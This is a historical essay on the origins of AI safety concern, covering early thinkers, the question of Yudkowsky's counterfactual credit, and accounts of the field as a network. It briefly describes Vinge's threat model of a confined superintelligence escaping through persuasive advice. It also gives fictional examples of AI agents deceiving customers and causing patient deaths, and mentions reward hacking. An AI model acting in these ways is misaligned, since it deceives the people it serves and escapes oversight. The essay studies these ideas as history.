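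Turing and Wiener both pass the test, but they did not reach the concern fully separately. Both named Butler as a forerunner, and Wiener also drew on folk tales about wishes granted too literally. Wiener added an explanation of how the old fear could come true in machines that learn.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results (Vinge, 1993). He thought the two obvious safeguards would both fail. The first was to confine the machine. Vinge asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice"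 that led to freedom. The second was to build rules into the machine, like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favor the more dangerous versions.

Vinge also reached the concern independently of Yudkowsky. His sources include I. J. Good, the engineer Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec and a good deal of science fiction. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of an intelligence explosion, although Good had touched on them in a 1959 lecture that Vinge did not cite. Vinge influenced Yudkowsky, who read him as a teenager. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* begins with Good in 1965, so Yudkowsky's own institute did not present the worry as his discovery.

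### Early cases in other languages

The fear also appeared early outside the English-speaking world. Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", showed artificial workers wiping out nearly all of humanity. In Poland, Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae* (1964) discussed machines that amplify intelligence and the danger of letting one govern a society. Vinge's bibliography lists a 1966 Swedish book that the physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote under a pseudonym, published in English as *The Tale of the Big Computer* and *The End of Man?*

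All three works are early enough to count as separate, although two are fiction and Lem knew Wiener's writing on cybernetics. They show that the fear existed outside one American network, but not that anyone in Sweden, Czechoslovakia or Poland had begun research on controlling such machines. However, people who work in English wrote most histories of AI safety, and they could easily have missed such research.

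### Safety research inside computer science

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, formalized part of the problem mathematically in *The First Law of Robotics*. They started with everyday accidents, such as a road-repair robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller on the highway, or a program that deletes irreplaceable files when told to free up disk space. In both cases the machine does what someone asked but causes harm in the process.

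Their solution was to give the machine two kinds of constraint. "Dont-disturb" constraints protect conditions that the machine must never spoil, even if a person orders it to. "Restore" constraints cover things, such as compressed files, that it may disturb but should put back afterwards unless doing so would conflict with its orders.

For example, let C(f) mean that file f either still exists or has a backup on tape. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of the machine's n actions. The machine obeys the dont-disturb constraint if, for every file f and every step j from 1 to n,

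if C(f) is true in W₀, then C(f) is true in Wⱼ.

Dont-disturb constraints forbid the machine from causing new damage but don't require it to repair existing damage. A machine that does nothing satisfies all of them, so they can never contradict one another.

If an action threatens such a constraint, the planning program can check whether the unwanted effect was already present, prevent the effect by changing the conditions under which the action takes place, or make it harmless, for instance by backing up a file before deleting it. If none of these works, the program must refuse the action and look for another plan.

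Weld and Etzioni could detect harm this way without heavy computation, but only under generous assumptions. The machine needed all the relevant information about the world, nothing else could change the world while it worked, and every action had to have a predictable effect. Someone also had to define harm in advance. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged most of these limits and presented the work as a call for more research.

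Weld and Etzioni, who named Asimov as their source, pass the test, but for a milder concern than Vinge's. They worried about lost files and blocked roads, which are closer to the technical agenda of 2016, which included harmful side effects, than to the extinction Vinge feared. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article by Clarke (1993), examined what the laws meant for information technology. The second part appeared in January 1994, the same year as Weld and Etzioni's paper, and they did not cite it. This looks like a small multiple discovery, though both drew on Asimov.

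Machine ethics, the study of how machines could make moral decisions, is another largely separate tradition. The philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues published a paper on artificial moral agents in 2000, before Yudkowsky's first book-length design. Allen and Wendell Wallach published the book *Moral Machines* in 2009, which prompted further work on more practical problems. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a specialist in rescue robots recalled that her own paper on responsible robotics came about when she began reading *Moral Machines*. She was tired of hearing researchers invoke Asimov, including one who told the press that his robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it was actually avoiding sources of heat.

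Machine ethics had its own books and researchers, so it was more than a passing worry. But its central question was how a machine should choose between right and wrong, which can arise even with machines far too weak to threaten humanity. The field counts as an independent source of work on safe machines, but only weakly as a source of the concern about losing control.

### The AAAI panel

The first large group of established AI researchers to examine the fear of losing control of AI was a panel that met in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened the panel and chaired it with the computer scientist Bart Selman. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 paper. The list does not include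 Stuart Russell or anyone from the Singularity Institute.

The panel held its final meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), that the members were generally skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. But the members agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion".

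The AAAI panel did not adopt the concern, nor did it come to the subject independently. AAAI had asked it to consider "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms". The chairs mentioned Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near*, and a widespread sense of urgency among non-experts. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist. The concern may also have reached the panel from the Singularity Institute through Kurzweil, whose website had helped sponsor the institute's 2006 conference at Stanford, though the chairs did not mention the institute.

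### Later researchers and their own accounts

Stuart Russell's case is mixed. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, included a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, though Russell later recalled that it had reached no firm conclusion. In 1998 he proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from what they do. He later made a version of this idea central to his approach to safety. He therefore seems to have arrived at both the question and the method without Yudkowsky's influence.

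His public warnings came later. In his 2019 book, Russell described a 2013 lecture in London in which he named success in AI as a candidate for the biggest event in humanity's future. In April 2014, he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published an article warning against complacency about superintelligent machines. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared a few months later, so it cannot have prompted the article. But Russell's textbook had discussed Yudkowsky's ideas since 2009, so those ideas could have influenced him. For this reason, the warnings that made him prominent don't count as independent, though the question he asked in 1995 does.

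Steve Omohundro derived his account of AI drives from the economic theory of rational agents. But in his 2008 paper he thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for discussion and feedback, so his case does not meet the second part of the test. The acknowledgment does not show who gave which idea to whom.

Nick Bostrom showed an early interest in superintelligence in a 1998 paper, two years before the Singularity Institute opened, but that paper was mainly about how soon it might arrive. He discussed the danger more directly in a 2002 paper on existential risks, using an example almost identical to Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe of 2001. The two men had also belonged to the same futurist mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom probably took up superintelligence without Yudkowsky's help, but his published warnings do not count as independent.

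Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, clearly did not reach the concern separately. He dates his serious interest in superintelligence to a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. He later wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and co-authored some of DeepMind's safety research. His own account is strong evidence of Yudkowsky's influence because he had a successful career that did not depend on flattering Yudkowsky.

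Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientists to warn of the danger from AI, both say they changed their minds around the beginning of 2023. Hinton has said he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind after concluding that digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a system can share what each of them learns. Bengio has attributed his change to ChatGPT, and has said he already knew the arguments about catastrophic risk but had not given them enough weight. Their reasons may well be their own, but by 2023 the arguments were too widespread for either man to count as having reached the concern separately.

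| Person or group | First dated concern | Known channel from Yudkowsky's circle | Source they give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1951 | None possible | Butler | Passes |
| Wiener | 1959 | None possible | Butler, folk tales | Passes |
| Vinge | 1993 | None known | Good, Drexler, Moravec, science fiction | Passes |
| Weld and Etzioni | 1994 | None known | Asimov | Passes for everyday harms |
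| Machine ethics | 2000 | None known at the start | Varies by author | Passes for a related concern |
| AAAI panel | 2009, mostly skeptical | Possibly through Kurzweil | Public and scientific anxieties | Fails |
| Russell | 1995 (question), 2013–14 (warnings) | Discussed Yudkowsky in 2009 | His own question about success | Passes for the question only |
| Omohundro | 2008 | Thanked Yudkowsky | Economic theory | Fails |
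| Bostrom | 2002 | Shared mailing list | Early interest in superintelligence | Fails for the published warnings |
| Legg | 2000 | Yudkowsky's talk | Yudkowsky's talk | Fails |
| Hinton | 2023 | Wide exposure by then | Advantages of digital learning | Cannot pass the second part |
| Bengio | 2023 | Already knew the arguments | ChatGPT | Cannot pass the second part |

The clearest cases of people reaching the concern independently all date from before 2000. Others may have done so later, but as Yudkowsky's arguments spread, fewer people could show that they had never encountered them.

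### Why the task fell to students

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has asked why nobody founded the field until about 2000, even though Vinge had already set out much of the framework in 1993. It puzzled him even more that the founders were what he called "a bunch of kids/students" rather than people with established credentials. Vinge was a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, but as far as Dai knew, he had no contact with anyone in AI safety.

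Dai's history suggests one reason. As a college freshman in 1994, he read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* and began to worry about an AI takeover. But he assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem, so he went into cryptography. Yudkowsky also read Vinge, but at first he wanted to bring the singularity closer. Dai remembers that Bostrom was worried early but had to work his way through academia before he could start an institute. Dai concluded that founding such a field takes a very rare combination of circumstances.

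Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, was less surprised. He thought young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older researchers are more attached to existing ways of thinking and have more to lose. He also thought seven years was not a long delay.

Dai replied that established researchers had founded every field that came to mind: cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory. He conceded that these fields were narrower and more mathematical than AI safety. John von Neumann was established when he helped create game theory, but some founders of the other fields were not. Turing was in his early twenties when he wrote his 1936 paper on computation, Ralph Merkle began his work on public-key cryptography as an undergraduate, and Gregory Chaitin was very young when he helped invent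 algorithmic information theory. Unlike a student warning about machines that did not exist, most of these young founders could present a result that a senior mathematician could check.

The AAAI panel answers Dai's puzzle more directly. By 2009 leading researchers had heard the warning, but most did not believe it. According to Horvitz and Selman, AI scientists openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing. Unlike a teenager reading Vinge, people who had watched earlier predictions fail had good reason to doubt new ones. The subject could also damage a scientist's reputation. Burden and colleagues quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about threats to humanity's survival but placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

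Dai's story also shows that worrying about a problem is not enough to start a continuing line of work. He had the worry at about 18 and did nothing about it for years. Somebody has to stay with the problem and state it in a form that other people can take up. Vinge did neither. He argued that nobody could stop superhuman AI, confine it or safely bind it with rules, which left would-be researchers little to do about controlling it. The research projects he listed were about using computers to make people more intelligent, and he admitted that some of them looked frightening too. Weld and Etzioni did state a problem that others could work on, but Etzioni did not come to fear superintelligence, and in 2016 he argued publicly that most experts did not see it as a threat.

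Established scientists eventually began sustained work on the subject. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running project of that name to the AAAI panel. Selman and another panel member, Michael Wellman, joined Russell's Berkeley center when it opened in 2016. In his slides, Selman said that many AI researchers had changed their minds within five years of the panel, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. On his account, progress in AI persuaded them more than the outsiders' arguments did. But they had already heard those arguments, which may have affected how they interpreted the progress.

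## Would the field exist without him?

Counterfactual credit measures a person's contribution by how different things would have been without them. It can differ sharply from credit for being first. Yudkowsky may have been the first to work steadily on AI alignment, but if somebody else was about to start, his counterfactual credit for the field's existence is small.

Nobody can observe how the field would have developed without him, and the people who know its early years best are mostly people he influenced. They may overrate him out of gratitude, or underrate him because what they learned from him now seems obvious.

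People who imagine a world without Yudkowsky have to decide what else to remove. Some remove only him, others remove Bostrom as well, and one writer also removes three AI companies. Many of their disagreements come from this choice.

### Guesses about a world without Yudkowsky

Most published attempts to answer this question are comments in online discussions among people in the field. One of the most detailed comes from a commenter who knows Yudkowsky and describes their relations as tense. The commenter guessed that AI safety would be "somewhat but not incredibly different" without him, though probably substantially worse overall. In the commenter's view, Bostrom, the researcher Carl Shulman and their friends were already discussing the subject. Shulman would have met Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy's move into AI safety, and talked to him about the danger. Paul Christiano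 would probably have come across the arguments too, perhaps later, and early effective altruists would have accepted them more slowly.

The same commenter thought the field's ideas would probably be better by now without Yudkowsky. In the commenter's view, he is very good at naming things and explaining why they matter, and he saw early how important AI was, but other people had already proposed most of the ideas he spread. If the ideas would be better without him but the situation still worse, the field would have lost mainly time and people.

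This guess relies heavily on Bostrom, who was on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky in the 1990s and cited him in 2003. If Yudkowsky influenced the people who would have taken his place, their work would also have been weaker without him.

A reply disputed the step about effective altruism. LessWrong was one of three early communities from which effective altruism grew. Without LessWrong, the movement could have developed a quite different culture and might not have taken up AI. This objection is serious because effective altruism later supplied much of the field's money and staff.

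Karnofsky's own path gives some evidence on this question. According to *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, Karnofsky first heard the arguments of Yudkowsky's institute in 2007 but did not take them seriously, largely because few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. He changed his mind after prominent people praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015.

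But Bostrom's book may have depended on Yudkowsky. Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that it "packaged up" arguments that Yudkowsky and others had been making for years. Bostrom had published on superintelligence in 1998, so he would probably have written about it without Yudkowsky, but it is less clear that he would have written a book about controlling it.

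One researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents considered what he would have done without Yudkowsky. He was sure he would not have worked out the case for AI risk alone, and unsure how much attention he would have paid to alignment. He would probably have done similar mathematics, but perhaps for biology or for making AI more capable. His account is better evidence than most of the guesses, because people know their own careers better than they know the history of a field. However, he also said that the arguments seemed obviously correct once he looked at them, so he needed somebody to point them out, but it did not have to be Yudkowsky.

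In the discussion of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, a defender reported that Yudkowsky had withheld many of his arguments for years to see whether anyone else would produce them. The defender thought dozens of people could easily have reached these arguments independently, and took the absence of such people as evidence that the arguments were hard to find. This is a fair inference, but the test was biased because people who followed Yudkowsky's blog knew he had more to say and could wait for it.

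Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky may not have found them alone either, since he had argued about AI online with people such as Bostrom before he changed his mind. A group may have discovered together what none of its members would have discovered separately. If so, removing any one member could have prevented the discovery, and each could claim full counterfactual credit for it. Counterfactual credit therefore doesn't have to add up to 100%.

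Some people think Yudkowsky mainly influenced how people in the field think. One commenter argued that AI safety would have arisen without him, but would have attracted passionate people who repeated whatever spread well and avoided conflict with allies. Others replied that effective altruists had brought high standards of their own, that the field may have attracted careful people more than it made people careful, and that most subcultures think they are unusually thoughtful. Any estimate of his contribution should also subtract the harm he may have done to the field's reputation. A critic suggested that fewer people would have discovered the subject without his fiction and essays, but that the field might have looked less fringe without his more exotic scenarios.

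### A quieter path to advanced AI

The most elaborate counterfactual is a short alternative history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. In this version, Hinton and Russell never start worrying about AI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Large language models appear in 2021 as a minor service from cloud computing companies, which regard them as useful software and never call them general intelligence. Models reach the computing scale of GPT-3.5 in 2025, about three years later than in reality.

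When these systems fail, companies add dashboards. A customer service agent learns to close complaints by telling people that an engineer has already visited. A hospital's agent writes discharge plans in jargon that nurses copy without fully understanding, and patients die. Because development starts more slowly, it ends more explosively. By 2028 the technology has nearly caught up with a fast real-world forecast, but hardly anyone has studied how to control it.

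The story's writer intended it to challenge the assumption that a world without Yudkowsky would have had more time to make AI safe, but conceded that it was not evidence. It also can't isolate Yudkowsky's contribution, because it removes the concerns of two leading scientists, who may have had their own reasons to worry.

A commenter thought that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much like the real one. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, the chess computer Deep Blue was famous, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake people. Engineers would have pursued better chatbots and game-playing programs anyway. The commenter guessed that AI would be perhaps six to twelve months behind, and thought that Yudkowsky had sped things up slightly by introducing founders to funders, but that other combinations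 of people would have done something similar.

The writer replied that this treated technology as predetermined, and gave the example of solar power, which had languished for a couple of decades without excitement and market pressure. The two disagreed mainly about the speed and character of AI development, and both expected less attention to catastrophe and less work on alignment. But the commenter had ruled out any direct replacement for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and so left out the people who might have founded the field instead.

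### Blame for speeding up AI

Critics also use counterfactuals to blame the field for the AI race. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who warned about superintelligence inspired entrepreneurs to build it by persuading them that it was possible and enormously powerful. DeepMind got early funding through Yudkowsky's circle. Yudkowsky's arguments and a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, inspired OpenAI's founders. At the conference, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety, months before they helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor adds that from 2015 to 2022, leading effective altruists backed conferences where AI companies could recruit.

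Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he warned two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, that their campaign could make things worse. Both knew the argument and found it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk. If he remembers correctly, they bear more responsibility for any resulting harm because they foresaw the possibility. However, he wrote about the conversations 12 years later and gave only his side. He has long belonged to the wider rationalist community, which gave him good access to its leaders but means he is not a detached observer.

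Others make similar charges. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) describes people who warn of extinction as some of the AI industry's biggest champions. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some people in the field said its mistakes included supporting the leading AI companies, which led to a race. Participants disagreed, and others thought the mistake was calling for a pause in AI development.

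Altman's 2023 post about Yudkowsky is the best-known evidence for the charge. According to Smoking Robot, Altman said that DeepMind had needed help with funding when AGI was far from respectable. If so, few other investors would have stepped in, and an introduction mattered more than it would today. But Hagey traces part of Altman's interest in AI to the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that technology had stagnated, a complaint that does not depend on fear of superintelligence.

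Three participants in the online discussions gave very different estimates of how much the field sped up AI, none of them based on a calculation. One, who was angry about what had happened, put the acceleration at around five years. Another gave a probability of about 3% that people close to the rationalist community had sped AI up by more than a decade. A third argued that even if they gave AGI research a ten-year head start, AGI would arrive less than four years earlier, because demand for video games would have kept making powerful chips cheaper anyway, and eventually somebody would have tried training very large models on them and made much faster progress.

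The main defense is that a delay might not have helped. Companies with no interest in catastrophic risk could have led the field, with cheaper hardware and less time to notice problems. One participant said they would not give up the history of LessWrong, including its explanation of the alignment problem, for five extra years. The opposing view is that some research needs years of sustained thought, and hiring more people later can't make up for lost years. Both arguments depend on how people would have used the extra time, and if nobody had warned about the risks, they might not have used it for safety.

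The 2026 retrospective *What just happened?* makes the different and broader accusation that people hired to work on alignment played a major role in making AI more capable, which helped the three leading AGI companies. It mostly blames funders and researchers who worked closely with those companies, and places little blame on MIRI for its early approaches to Silicon Valley. Even if the retrospective is right about the field, little of this blame falls on Yudkowsky personally.

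He also rejects the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. If two groups cause a harm that either would have caused alone, removing one of them changes nothing, so a purely counterfactual standard would excuse both. He thinks both are responsible for taking part. His example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which was only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged but more than a fifth of the $133 million they reportedly gave.

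Commenters asked him how he was assessing the counterfactual. One suggested that improving AI was easier than aligning it, and that drawing attention to AGI will always lead some people to race for it. If no available strategy would have produced a better balance, the bad outcome does not show that anyone made a mistake. This argument is persuasive as a defense of warning people, but less so as a defense of funding or joining the companies, since people could have warned about AI without doing either.

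If people are responsible for what they take part in, they also deserve credit for it. Yudkowsky would then deserve real credit for his early work on AI safety, even if somebody else would have done it a few years later.

### Applying the formula

The earlier formula for the chance that somebody else would have made a discovery can show what each side has to assume:

1 − e^(−(1−s)m)

Here m is the expected number of people who would do what Yudkowsky did in the 20 years from 2000, s is his share of m, and (1 − s)m is the expected number of other people.

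Between 1950 and 2000, Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge all raised the idea that machines might escape human control. That is four people in 50 years, or roughly 1.6 every 20 years. The cautious assumption is that this rate stayed the same, and the generous one is that it nearly tripled as computers improved and the internet spread.

Institutions are harder to estimate. Nobody in the chronology founded one for this purpose before 2000. A rate of 0.3 foundings every 20 years fits that record well, since it gives a 47% chance of seeing none in 50 years. But Bostrom and Russell both founded institutes between 2000 and 2020. If we generously assume that both would have done so without Yudkowsky, there are three founders with equal shares.

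| What others would have to supply | m | s | Expected number of others | Chance by 2020 | Median wait from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, cautious | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 80% | 9 years |
| Idea, generous | 5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 99% | 3 years |
| Institution, cautious | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 26% | 46 years |
| Institution, generous | 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 86% | 7 years |

The idea would probably have appeared again under either set of assumptions. This applies only to the general worry, because a more exact argument such as instrumental convergence would have a lower m. The result for the institution depends heavily on the assumptions. Changing only m from the cautious to the generous value raises the chance from 26% to 59%, while changing only s raises it to 49%.

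Both numbers depend on whether Bostrom and Russell would have founded institutes without Yudkowsky. If only one of them would have, the expected number of institutes is 1, the chance of at least one is 63%, and the median wait is 14 years. The generous case assumes that both would have. It also requires conditions to have changed greatly around 2000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no institute in the previous 50 years would have been under 1%. Conditions may well have changed that much, since the internet made it easier for scattered people to find one another and the technology industry produced donors. But Russell did not open his center until 2016, after Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's work had made the subject better known, so he was probably not fully independent.

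By the same formula, Yudkowsky could deserve much credit for AI safety and little blame for the AI race. Many well-funded researchers wanted to build more capable AI, and Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever would have worked on it without LessWrong, but in 2000 hardly anyone was trying to make a career of controlling it. This defense is weakest for the funding of the first companies that openly aimed at AGI. If Altman is right about how disreputable that goal was, such companies may have been nearly as hard to replace as the first safety institute.

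## Accounts that credit networks and institutions

Estimates of what would have happened without Yudkowsky depend on what Bostrom, Russell and others would have done instead. That depends on how these people found one another, earned a living and attracted successors, which is the main subject of collective accounts.

Such accounts usually describe a series of steps. Mailing lists bring scattered people together, institutes hire some of them, and meetings and open letters draw in outsiders. Papers then turn a worry into problems students can work on, and training programs produce the next group of researchers. Frickel and Gross's theory of academic movements includes similar elements, so the pattern is not unique to AI safety.

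### From a mailing list to a training center

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians mailing list, where they could post without credentials. Yudkowsky was a teenager without a degree, and Bostrom was still a student. As far as Wei Dai knows, Vernor Vinge stayed off the early lists, which may help explain why his 1993 essay inspired individuals but did not lead to an organization.

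The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, paid researchers to work on the subject full time, which a mailing list could not do. Burden and colleagues add that the research centers and online communities of the 2000s made the field's vocabulary more standard.

The institute also employed researchers who disagreed with its founder, Bostrom. Eric Drexler and Ben Garfinkel both questioned assumptions behind the argument of *Superintelligence*. Drexler suggested that advanced AI might consist of many services, each performing a limited task, instead of one general agent. Garfinkel argued that even if most possible AI designs would lead an AI to acquire resources, it doesn't follow that the AI people build will do so. He pointed out that most combinations of open and closed windows on an airplane include at least one open window, but engineers still build planes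 with all of them closed. Bostrom deserves credit for the institute, but a history of his ideas alone would leave out this work.

A January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico did the most to bring in outsiders. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls it a landmark and reports that it led to a research agenda and an open letter signed by over 8,000 people. The letter called for AI to be safe and beneficial, a request mild enough to sign without fearing human extinction. This probably helped by giving established researchers a respectable way to associate themselves with the subject.

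Belfield lists eight new groups that appeared between December 2014 and November 2017, including OpenAI and Russell's Berkeley center. The Puerto Rico conference cannot explain all of them. The earliest, on fairness and accountability in machine learning, began a month before the conference, and the Algorithmic Justice League grew out of concern about bias. Belfield worked at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, so he may have seen the conference as more central than a bias researcher would have.

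*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they set out five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted;
- supervising systems whose work is too costly for people to check in full;
- letting a system explore without doing damage;
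- keeping it reliable in conditions unlike those in its training.

A student could work on any of these without having a view about superintelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* connects the first problem to Bostrom's paperclips and the second to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines. But Weld and Etzioni had already formalized side effects in 1994, starting from Asimov, so the first problem may resemble Bostrom's example without having come from it.

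Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened two months after the paper. A university center can train doctoral students, which gives a field a regular supply of new researchers with ordinary academic qualifications. Rohin Shah, whose newsletter helped spread the word "alignment", did his doctorate there.

By the 2020s, a newcomer could enter AI safety through its groups and forums without meeting any of the field's founders. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums about the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. None of these steps requires contact with Yudkowsky, though he founded one of the main forums.

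### AI safety as an epistemic community

That study, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the most developed collective account. They analyzed the channels that spread the AI safety community's ideas, from web forums to prize competitions, to learn which social, intellectual and organizational practices create and sustain the community.

They concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. In their view, the community's activities reinforce one another. For example, a forum might attract a reader, a career adviser might steer that reader into research, and the reader's papers might then give the forum something new to discuss. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organizations, the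 community keeps its influence on public debate even if one of its organizations fails.

Events soon tested this last claim. Ahmed started the research in 2022, when a fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the community a lot of money. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked her co-authors at the time why the study would matter if the whole community dissolved within a year. The fund did collapse, but the community grew. This is good evidence that AI safety no longer depended on any single patron by 2022, but weak evidence about the field in 2000, when a few people could have ended the work by giving up.

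Ahmed's interviews also suggest that people join for reasons other than the arguments. She told Hendrix that she often met people wearing effective altruism clothing who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she described members who came from a handful of mostly technical disciplines and had read the same few books. Historians who trace only who persuaded whom would miss people who joined for the community.

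Ahmed said on Overthink that she and her colleagues began identifying who worked on AI safety by looking at Bankman-Fried's fund. Because he was an effective altruist donor, this starting point biased the study toward people close to effective altruism, which may make the community look more unified than it was. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth.

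The paper appeared in First Monday's 2024 special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors explained that reviewers elsewhere had found some of these papers too negative about the AI community or too quick to generalize about it. Ahmed criticizes AI safety researchers for building on forum posts that were not peer reviewed, and a milder version of that caution applies to papers reviewed by fellow contributors.

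Some separate evidence supports the charge of insularity. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for any independent replication, outside audit or external test of their main claim, and found none. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but the result suggests that independent checks are uncommon.

Belfield also describes an epistemic community, but a much larger one that includes nearly everyone who works on AI or campaigns about its effects. To explain why its activism succeeded, he draws on earlier research and lists conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments, none of which requires a founder. It helps, for instance, if the issue is new and uncertain, and if the experts can reach decision-makers before positions become fixed.

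His second explanation is that AI researchers were scarce, so their employers had to listen to them. In 2018, after 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing a military contract, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. This explanation is almost purely collective, but it only explains how an existing community got what it wanted, and the military contract had little to do with fear of superintelligence.

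### Six accounts compared

Burden and colleagues divide the field's history into three eras: speculation before 2000, more formal work from 2000 to 2014, and rapid growth after *Superintelligence*. They attribute the growth to the book's publicity and to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that took off in 2012. Deep learning gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like and encouraged them to run experiments. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom contributed to the 2012 breakthrough, so on this account part of the field's growth had a cause outside the field.

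Richard Ngo has proposed four waves of people. He calls the first wave the founders, meaning those who set up the field's early institutions and ideas before about 2015, and he names eleven:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Wei Dai, Shane Legg, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, all of whom appear in earlier sections;
- Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute;
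- Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality;
- Scott Alexander, a blogger;
- Geoff Anders, the founder of the research group Leverage.

Ngo's "old guard", such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, joined or supported the founders in the same period. The "safety scalers", including Ngo, arrived between about 2015 and 2020, and the "newcomers" came later. He warned that he based all this on intuition, gossip and other unreliable sources, so his list is best read as evidence of whom insiders regard highly.

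Ngo's eleven founders were also closely connected. At least seven worked at the Singularity Institute or wrote for the blogs around it. Vassar, Salamon and Shulman worked with Yudkowsky at the institute, while Hanson, Dai and Alexander wrote for Overcoming Bias or LessWrong.

The other three histories are short passages in papers on other subjects. *Mind the Gap!* studies co-authorship, *Studying People to Study AI* surveys 93 researchers about experiments with human subjects, and Navaie proposes standards of evidence. These passages are useful mainly for showing what researchers now repeat as background.

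| Account | Starts in | People named at or near the origin | Institutions named | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden and colleagues, 2023 | 1950 | Turing, Good and Vinge, then mainly Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Singularity Institute, Future of Humanity Institute | Wiener, and computer scientists' safety research in the 1990s |
| Ngo's waves | No date given; founders active before about 2015 | Eleven founders | OpenAI and DeepMind, as signs of growth | Everyone before Yudkowsky's generation; Russell |
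| *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, 2024 | Early 2000s | Not compared, since it explains the field by practices | Web forums, career advice services, the FTX Future Fund | Parallel communities such as AI ethics, by choice |
| *Mind the Gap!*, 2025 | No date given | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | None, only effective altruism as a movement | Everyone before Bostrom and Yudkowsky; the early institutes |
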